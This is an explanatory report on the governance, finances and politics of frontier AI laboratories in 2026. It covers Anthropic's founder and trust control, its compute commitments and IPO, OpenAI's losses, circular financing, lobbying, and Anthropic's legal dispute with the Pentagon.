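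A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote their share. If one of them left and the remaining six split three to three, the share would follow the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders would decide the matter. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being at fault, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report.

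Public shareholders would then choose three directors, and the trust would still elect the majority. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make a quick takeover difficult.

The trustees aren't entirely independent of Anthropic. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The committee they must notify includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors for that job, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is partly "a gamble" on the trustees' character.

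If the trustees neglected their duties, few outsiders could take them to court. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. At the price of the share sale, such a stake would cost tens of billions of dollars. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of Anthropic but probably wouldn't qualify, because their Class N shares have no votes. The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the agreement without meeting this test.

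### Whether the founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concluded that founders and employees can override the trust if they act together. They would most plausibly do this by changing the rules that give the trust its powers, which the founders could not do without employees' votes. They could not outvote the trust on an ordinary decision, such as whether to release a model, because Class F has no say over the trust's four directors and Anthropic describes Class E as voting only on limited matters, which Popular AI calls "specified protections".

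That would give some protection against the founders, but perhaps not much. Employees depend on the founders for their jobs and own shares whose value depends on growth. At OpenAI in 2023, more than nine in ten employees sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's staff might be more independent, since many joined because they were worried about AI. But the trust matters most when the whole company wants to move faster than the trustees think is safe, and employees would be unlikely to defend it then.

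The founders might not need a vote to put pressure on the board. Four directors chosen by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei, just as four directors dismissed Altman. But if the other founders and most of the staff threatened to leave with him, those directors would face the same choice as OpenAI's board, and no share class can prevent that.

### How much influence investors have

Anthropic's investors lost formal power when the company went public. Before then, preferred shareholders elected one director, and loops notes that this director's approval had once let the board pass certain important decisions without a 61% majority. The founders now control that seat and two others. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve the new structure. According to The Information's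 *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the purpose was to help insulate the founders from outside pressure.

Investors often accept such terms when they badly want the shares. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of the American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Investors may also expect the founders to seek profit without being told to. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged 80% to charity, which would still leave each of them about $4 billion. The charities would also gain from a higher share price.

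Contracts give Anthropic's suppliers another kind of influence. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the listing and Google owned 13.4%. Neither has a general vote, but suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which delivery milestones release payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

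An owner with ordinary shareholder rights can control a laboratory directly. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would keep the most powerful AI out of a single company's control. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google ended the talks in 2021. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its own AI research group, and the founders had no vote that could block the merger.

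The evidence that investors changed a laboratory's governance is strongest for OpenAI. Its investors made their money conditional on a restructuring, which removed the cap on their returns. Microsoft gained rights that the board had once been able to withhold. But the company had also planned to end the nonprofit's control, and state officials preserved it, so investors got less than the company had proposed. OpenAI's managers also wanted the money and the new structure, and nobody has shown that investors forced a reluctant company to change.

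It is harder to show that investors have changed decisions about safety. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its structure could lead it to act against their financial interests, even in the long term. It also said it had declined to build image and video generators, partly to keep its computing power for research and safety. Mowshowitz thought the same document played down the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Selling shares to the public could explain this, but a filing can't show what the directors would do when a launch was at stake.

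As a practical test, Sharma suggests asking whether a company has budgeted for a 90-day delay before it approves a launch. If the company can't afford to wait, the right to stop a release is of little use, whoever holds it. Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee is publicly known to have blocked a release the chief executive wanted. They may never have needed to, may have settled disagreements privately, or may have given way. Board minutes could show which, but neither company publishes them.

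## Whether the finances are sound and who bears the risk

Whether a laboratory can afford to delay a launch depends on its finances. Anthropic's published accounts and OpenAI's leaked ones suggest that the two companies are in very different positions.

### Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, which Nolan called one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Yet its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

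Most of the loss, $72.4 billion, came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion and lets the lenders swap the debt for a billion shares, worth $10 each at the time. If the share price rises to $50, the lenders' claim is worth $50 billion. A company that records its notes at their current value must then show a debt of $50 billion and count the extra $40 billion as a loss, even though it has paid out no money. When the lenders take their shares, the debt disappears from the accounts.

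The other shareholders still bear the $40 billion cost. The lenders paid $10 billion for shares that would cost a new investor $50 billion, so the other shareholders own less of the company than if it had waited and sold shares at the higher price. But the company can pay its bills as easily as before. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's notes effectively converted into shares already.

The operating loss leaves out such revaluations and is a better guide to the business. It was $693 million in the first half of 2026, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier. Anthropic also reports an "adjusted" profit of $1.6 billion for the period, which excludes the cost of the shares it gives to staff and its non-cash donations to charity.

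Anthropic then went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to an amended filing reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue rose by about 45% in three months, to $17.0 billion, and the loss was largely due to Anthropic buying $5 billion of computing capacity on short contracts. A company that does this probably has more customers than it can serve, which is better than having too few. On the adjusted measure, Anthropic still had a profit margin of 11% that quarter. The adjustment therefore removed about $2.4 billion of costs, and shares given to staff dilute other owners just as the notes do.

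Anthropic has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz calculated that it had raised $141 billion by October and still held $131 billion. It then planned to sell the public 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, with existing holders supplying fewer than 3% of them, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November. The final price was $83. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous initial public offering, and that trading opened at $111.50. Anthropic should now have around $200 billion.

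### What Anthropic has promised to spend

A company with $200 billion can still get into trouble if it has promised to spend $900 billion. News reports' estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to $900 billion, mainly because they count different contracts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives the $417 billion figure, which covers only leases of computing equipment and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives another total from the same filing, and Mowshowitz estimated all the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

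Anthropic caused some of the confusion by leaving its own total blank in October. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that the company listed $265.6 billion of minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, both as of 30 June, and about $245 billion of obligations added later. These add up to about $832 billion, but that sum counts some contracts twice.

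The most complete figure is newer and comes from the amendment of 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports it with a rough timetable. The last column of the table shows each amount divided by the length of its period.

| Period | Commitments falling due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
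| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at $68 billion a year. If sales stopped growing now, the first year's commitments would take all of that and leave nothing for salaries, though the company's cash could cover the gap for a while. To pay the $117 billion a year due later in the decade, it needs revenue at least 70% above the third-quarter pace. That seems plausible for a company that grew by 45% in three months. But it will have to sign more contracts to keep up with its rivals, so the bill will be higher.

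Some of these promises are also firmer than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) found that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it. Its contract with SpaceX could cost $45 billion by May 2029, at $1.25 billion a month, but Inter Capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, citing SpaceX's filing, reports that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore committed to paying SpaceX only about $3.75 billion at any given time.

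Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. Kahn reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave at short notice. At the end of June, customers had signed for about $10.8 billion of future work, while Anthropic had signed for $265.6 billion of minimum purchases, about 25 times as much. Its five largest customers brought in a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, so losing one could hurt. The company now offers discounts to businesses that sign fixed contracts for several years.

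Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that if Anthropic orders too little capacity, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. EconoTimes reports that he plans around a pessimistic growth forecast, near the 10th percentile. This is cautious by industry standards. But if the forecasts are accurate, growth will still fall below that level about one time in ten, and a lot of other people's debt now depends on Anthropic's payments.

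### OpenAI's leaked accounts

OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, well above its target of $10 billion, and spent $34 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). About $19 billion of the spending went on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing.

Subtracting OpenAI's 2025 costs from its revenue gives an operating loss of about $21 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports a net loss of $60.4 billion. The extra $40 billion or so appears to come from a rise in the value of investors' convertible holdings, which also caused most of Anthropic's net loss. The net losses therefore make the two companies look alike, but OpenAI's operating loss was about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, while Anthropic's was about four cents in the first half of 2026.

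OpenAI's losses have since grown. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, The Information reported revenue of about $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of around minus 122%, which implies an operating loss of about $7 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that the operating loss was $13.5 billion by the third quarter.

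Revenue had been growing fast enough to make such losses look like an investment. It rose by 50% between the second and third quarters, then stalled. People familiar with the figures told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% less than the company had hoped. They mostly blamed the weak reception of its new model, GPT-6.2. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) give the same account, probably from the Journal's sources. OpenAI didn't deny the figure in its reply, but stressed its growing advertising business and opportunities in cybersecurity.

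Annualised revenue is also uncertain because, as Landymore explains, OpenAI combines income from current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. Two months without growth could be a pause, but they matter more than usual because a company that loses this much money needs investors to believe in its growth.

Comparing OpenAI's $50 billion in revenue with Anthropic's $68 billion exaggerates the gap. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that OpenAI's revenue excludes the 20% that goes to Microsoft, while Anthropic doesn't subtract a similar cut that its cloud partners take. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through those partners' marketplaces. If they keep a fifth of it, Anthropic's revenue on OpenAI's basis falls to about $61 billion, still clearly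 ahead of OpenAI's.

Investors have become harder to persuade. OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in 2026, the largest private funding round on record. It is now seeking no more than $20 billion, less than it wanted in September, and the Financial Times reported that the company was struggling to raise even that. $20 billion would cover about four and a half months of operating losses at the third quarter's rate. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the earlier money is left.

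An audited filing would show whether OpenAI's finances are sound, but the company had not published its S-1 by early December. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now hopes to list its shares in the first half of 2027.

### How money goes in a circle

Many of the laboratories' investors are also their suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of spending in 2025 went to Microsoft, which owned more than a quarter of the company. People call it circular financing when a supplier funds a customer who then spends the money on the supplier's products.

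In April 2026, for example, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, with $5 billion paid at once and the rest due as Anthropic met certain milestones. It had already invested $8 billion. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon reports Anthropic's payments as revenue, and the promise of more helps it justify building data centres. Anthropic uses the computing to train and run Claude, and if Claude sells well, Amazon's shares in Anthropic gain value too.

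People worry about chipmakers investing in their own customers because the chipmakers' reported profits may not be real. Suppose a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a customer, who spends it all on chips that cost $400 million to make. The chipmaker reports $1 billion of sales and $600 million of profit. That profit is real if the customer's shares turn out to be worth $1 billion, but if they turn out to be worthless, the chipmaker has in effect given the chips away and lost the $400 million it spent making them. The chipmaker's investors may not find out which for several years.

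Defenders of these deals can point out that suppliers have long helped customers buy, as carmakers do when they lend to car buyers. A supplier may also understand a young company better than a bank does, and a share in the company's success is a reasonable reward for the risk.

Rolfes is more critical. He says the cloud companies are in effect paying for their own sales, and that Nvidia supports huge debts for OpenAI, which then buys Nvidia's chips. If a customer fails, a supplier that financed it loses its investment and a large part of its sales at once. This happened to the telephone-equipment maker Lucent, which lent heavily to new telecoms companies in the late 1990s and suffered badly when many of them went bankrupt.

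Both sides could agree to judge these deals by how much of the customer's spending comes from outside the circle. In the Amazon deal, new investment can pay for at most a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend. The other $75 billion has to come from Claude's users or other investors. Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, so users were covering its running costs by then. Some of those users may be start-ups that rely on investors' money themselves, and the accounts don't show how many.

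OpenAI does worse on this test. Its revenue covered less than 40% of its spending in 2025, and investors paid for the rest. Much of that money came from financial investors such as SoftBank rather than from suppliers, so the funding is less circular, but it still depends just as much on investors' optimism.

### From the laboratories to lenders and savers

If revenue falls short, the laboratories' shareholders lose first. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares when trading opened would lose about a quarter of their money if the price fell back to $83. The founders, staff and early investors would lose far more in dollars, but most of them paid much less for their shares.

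The next losses would fall on companies that have built for the laboratories. Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and data centre contracts run for 20. Global Data Center Hub notes that a lender can take back chips and lease them to someone else, whereas a gas plant built for one customer is worth little without that customer. Anthropic has agreed to pay for the fuel whatever the price, which protects the plant's owner for as long as Anthropic can pay.

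Lenders finance many of these companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identified nearly $50 billion of debt linked to Anthropic's expansion, about $35 billion of it for Google's AI chips. In such a deal, according to Forkast, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a separate company that borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. The lease payments repay the lenders, and the debt stays off Anthropic's balance sheet. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover part of any loss on the safest loans. Forkast puts the total for the chips at $71 billion, apparently because it includes a further $36 billion that was still being arranged.

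This spreads the risk but makes it hard to see. To assess it, a reader of Broadcom's accounts has to find the guarantee, judge how likely Anthropic is to stop paying, and guess what the used chips would then sell for. They would probably sell for little, because demand for chips would have fallen everywhere if a leading laboratory could not pay its rent.

Some lenders are already nervous. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar. Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly tried to pass some of their AI loans to other investors, which would make the banks safer but move the risk to funds that publish less about what they hold.

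The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was mainly concerned that trouble in one market had become more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's figures. The large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. The cloud companies' debts and other commitments, such as leases and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion.

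The $4 trillion includes ordinary debts of companies such as Microsoft and Amazon and is not a forecast of losses. These companies earn large profits from other businesses and could survive the failure of a laboratory. The Bank also said that the British financial system had been resilient and that recent falls in share prices had done little damage elsewhere. On the same day it announced lower capital requirements for British banks, which suggests it did not expect a crisis soon.

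Pension savers are exposed mainly because their funds own shares and bonds in these companies, often through funds that buy the whole market. Shares are the bigger danger. In a single week in November, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices later partly recovered. The Bank also described a less direct way savers could lose money. Some investors have borrowed to buy AI shares, and if those shares fall sharply, these investors may have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to repay their loans. Those sales would lower the price of the bonds, which pension funds hold in large amounts because they are supposed to be safe.

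The Bank thinks borrowing on this scale may be helping to push up interest rates around the world. If so, homeowners and governments may already be paying a little more to borrow, and they would bear this cost even if every laboratory succeeded.

### The dispute over a government backstop

Taxpayers would bear some of the risk directly if a government guaranteed the laboratories' debts. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps the government would help pay for its chips, and spoke of a federal "backstop". She withdrew the remark within hours. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout.

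A loan guarantee is valuable to a laboratory even if the government never has to pay. Suppose lenders would charge the laboratory 9% a year on $100 billion, but only 5% if the government promised to repay them if the laboratory couldn't. The laboratory would save $4 billion a year. Most of that $4 billion would have compensated lenders for the risk of default, which taxpayers would now bear, usually without receiving the money.

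Critics soon found a letter OpenAI had sent the White House in October 2025. In it, the company asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and suggested loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of equipment such as transformers. The letter is more consistent with Altman's statement than some critics acknowledged, because OpenAI didn't ask for guarantees of its own debts. But the tax credit would have made taxpayers pay part of the cost of data centres even if there were no crisis.

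A government that rules out rescuing the laboratories in good times may change its mind in a crisis. Governments rescued banks in 2008 because they feared the harm to everyone else, not because they had promised to. The case for rescuing a laboratory is weaker, since its customers could move to a rival's model fairly quickly. A rescue would be more likely if the laboratories' failure threatened their lenders or the cloud companies. The Bank of England warned that rising public debt has left governments less able to respond to such shocks.

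### Earlier forecasts and the missing figures

Predictions of an early collapse have not come true. In July 2024 the writer Ed Zitron argued that OpenAI would not survive more than two years unless it met several conditions. One was to raise more money than any start-up ever had, which OpenAI then did. He was right about how much money OpenAI would need, but those who took his argument as a forecast of bankruptcy underestimated how much investors would invest.

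Optimists have a mixed record too. OpenAI beat its revenue target for 2025 but is now well behind its projections for late 2026. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic hoped to break even in 2028. Anthropic already made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, but did not make one in the third. Epoch AI notes that lenders financed much of Anthropic's expansion before its revenue grew rapidly. Those loans look sound so far, but the lenders won't know whether they were until Anthropic has made years of payments.

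Anthropic could be a sound business and still a bad investment if its shares are overpriced. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated that a valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, with 40–50% of it left after the cost of serving customers. Anthropic listed at nearly $1.5 trillion. If the required revenue rises in proportion, it comes to roughly $540–700 billion, eight to ten times the current pace.

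Anthropic's profit on each sale looks higher than PitchBook assumed. Kahn reports that answering customers' requests cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15% of revenue, though this may leave out the cloud companies' cut. Future filings will show whether Anthropic can keep that margin as prices fall and whether its customers' commitments start to catch up with its own.

The most useful figures for judging OpenAI's finances would be its cash, its minimum payments for each of the next five years, and how many customers stay and spend more. Lenders also need to know what a three-year-old AI chip rents for when demand is weak. Nobody knows this yet, because there has been no slump since the boom began.

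## How laboratories and governments influence each other

Companies that have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres need a lot from governments, including building permits, electricity and laws that let them sell their products. Governments want the models for their armies and ministries, and some want a share of the profits. Each side can also do the other a lot of harm.

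### What the companies asked for

Critics often accuse the laboratories of calling for regulation in public while resisting it in private. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. A month later Time published documents obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. In one of them, a paper from September 2022, OpenAI told the Commission that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk and so should not automatically carry the heaviest duties in the EU's planned AI Act. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify such models as high-risk.

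These are official records, so there is little doubt about what OpenAI wanted. Its influence is less certain, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since GPT-3 was far weaker than the models Altman wanted to license. But Altman praised regulation in general after OpenAI had tried to narrow the one major law that was nearly finished.

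In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote public letters about California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and allowed the state to sue them. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Anthropic offered support only if legislators dropped a planned state agency and sharply limited the state's power to sue before a catastrophe had happened. Legislators made many of these changes, and Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

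Amodei now wants governments to be able to stop a training run before any harm occurs, which is much more than Anthropic would accept in 2024. The models have become more dangerous since then, which is a good reason to change one's mind. Anthropic was also much smaller then and had more to fear from strict rules.

In March 2025 OpenAI publicly asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. President Trump signed an order in December to curtail state laws, but Parekh notes that both Republican and Democratic states kept passing them. Congress had no general AI law to replace the state ones, so the practical effect of blocking them would have been fewer rules. Amodei opposed the ten-year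 ban and says any federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed.

### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million, much of it on subjects other than AI. The law requires companies to report these totals, which exclude lobbying in state capitals and in Europe.

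Much larger sums now go into elections.

| Political group | What it wants | Main AI donors by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules in place of state laws | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, $25 million; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, at least $25 million |
| Meta's own committees | State politicians friendly to AI companies | Meta, $65 million |
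| Public First Action | Safety and transparency rules, including in the states | Anthropic, $20 million |

The Brockmans' donations were personal, but Greg Brockman helps run OpenAI, and Leading the Future supports much the same policy that OpenAI had requested. The couple also gave $25 million to a committee that supports Trump. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

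According to Parekh, the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data centres won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. These results don't show whose political spending worked, even though they look like a poor return for donors who wanted states to do less. Leading the Future and Public First Action both backed candidates from both parties, and voters had many other concerns.

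### Contracts, chips and permits

Governments give the laboratories money, but not enough to make the largest ones dependent on it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The whole contract was worth roughly one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which averaged about $185 million a day.

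Officials have more power over chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though not consistently. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the stronger H200 if the government received 25% of the proceeds. Amodei has campaigned for tight controls throughout. He may well be right that the sales are dangerous, but the controls cost Anthropic almost nothing and hold back its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia loses the sales.

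The laboratories and the administration have both wanted faster permits. OpenAI asked for them in its March 2025 submission, and in July Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for the sites. Local authorities and governors still decide much of what companies can build, and several of the new governors won by promising to be stricter.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

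Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of the dispute, which began over two limits in Anthropic's terms. Anthropic had relaxed its rules for national security work but still barred the military from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to write AI contracts that allowed "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to agree.

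Amodei refused on the 26th. He argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a picture of someone's life. The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. Both arguments are serious, because a democracy shouldn't want private companies to set its military policy, but a company is normally free to decide what it will sell.

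Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own companies to refuse the same demands, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted the "lawful purposes" wording but said the contract still protected similar limits. Altman later conceded that the timing had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added stronger language on surveillance.

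Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a significant "supply chain risk", meaning that its presence in military systems endangered national security. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. The designation also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. This restriction mattered more than the lost contract because many large companies do some defence work.

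Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its opinions. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the supply chain risk designation made under the other power. Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

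The two rulings are compatible, because officials can have a real security concern and also want to punish a critic. The weakness of the majority's reasoning is that it could apply to almost any software supplier, since any of them could change its product in an update. Anthropic had openly refused two uses, which is different from secretly sabotaging the others.

The punishment has not crippled Anthropic, whose revenue grew more than thirteenfold in the first half of 2026, although the dispute was under way for most of that time. A start-up that depended on defence work could not have held out. The Pentagon still got AI on broader terms after Anthropic refused, because OpenAI was willing to supply it.

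### Export limits and other political risks

Some reports claim that the government also restricted exports of Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026, but the public evidence for this is weaker than for the Pentagon dispute. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) connects the Commerce Department and two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with export restrictions, but doesn't establish what the department ordered or for how long. The Biden administration set a precedent for such controls in its last days, when it issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

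Export limits on models could hurt a laboratory more than export limits on chips, because they could directly cut it off from foreign customers. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, found that Anthropic gave investors a narrower warning that future orders or laws could stop it from serving customers linked to China, and that Beijing might respond by blocking American models.

Anthropic's S-1 lists several other political dangers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the company's warning that its views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Nolan adds possible nationalisation to the list and reports Anthropic's fear that the Pentagon dispute will put customers off however the courts rule. By October the government had carried out one of these threats.

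### Money from the Gulf

Foreign governments can influence a laboratory by investing in it or by hosting its data centres. In 2024 Anthropic reportedly refused Saudi money on national security grounds. In July 2025 Wired published a leaked message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money.

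Amodei distinguished between taking money from the Gulf and building large data centres there. He opposed the data centres because they would give authoritarian governments control over part of the AI supply chain. He also foresaw that investors who might join the next funding round would gain some soft power over the company, even without votes. He planned to accept only money that came without conditions. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, helped lead another in February 2026.

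The leak is good evidence of motive, because Amodei was explaining an unpopular decision to his own staff. It doesn't show whether the investors have asked for anything since. Anthropic now has around $200 billion in cash, so it needs them much less.

In May 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt group of data centres that it planned to build in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42 and several American firms. It presented the project as a way to spread AI built on democratic values, although the UAE is not a democracy. Exporting the chips from the United States required licences from the American government, which gave it some control over both the laboratory and its host.

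### Whether a slowdown would favour its proposers

Regulatory capture is the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Critics have made this charge against all three main 2026 proposals to slow AI development.

The first and mildest was *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so it would place no burden on the companies unless a government later used the tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), reproduces a count suggesting that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. SpaceX's AI staff were absent from the signatories.

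In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March and still co-chair of his science council, told the companies to go ahead and slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to an approval process that would replace companies' liability for harm. Two weeks later the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

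*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined a law that Parekh thinks would come close to a licence to train, because an agency could block a model with dangerous abilities even before release. To answer one of Sacks's objections, Amodei proposed that companies that follow the rules should remain liable for harm. Sacks replied that the proposal was still regulatory capture. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models cannot.

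The table gives rough judgements of what Amodei's main proposals would cost different companies. The last row comes from a separate campaign by Anthropic.

| Proposal | Anthropic | Other large laboratories | Smaller and open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, including for internal models | Low: already writes them | Low to moderate | High if the law covers them |
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Low: already has some | Moderate | High if the law covers them |
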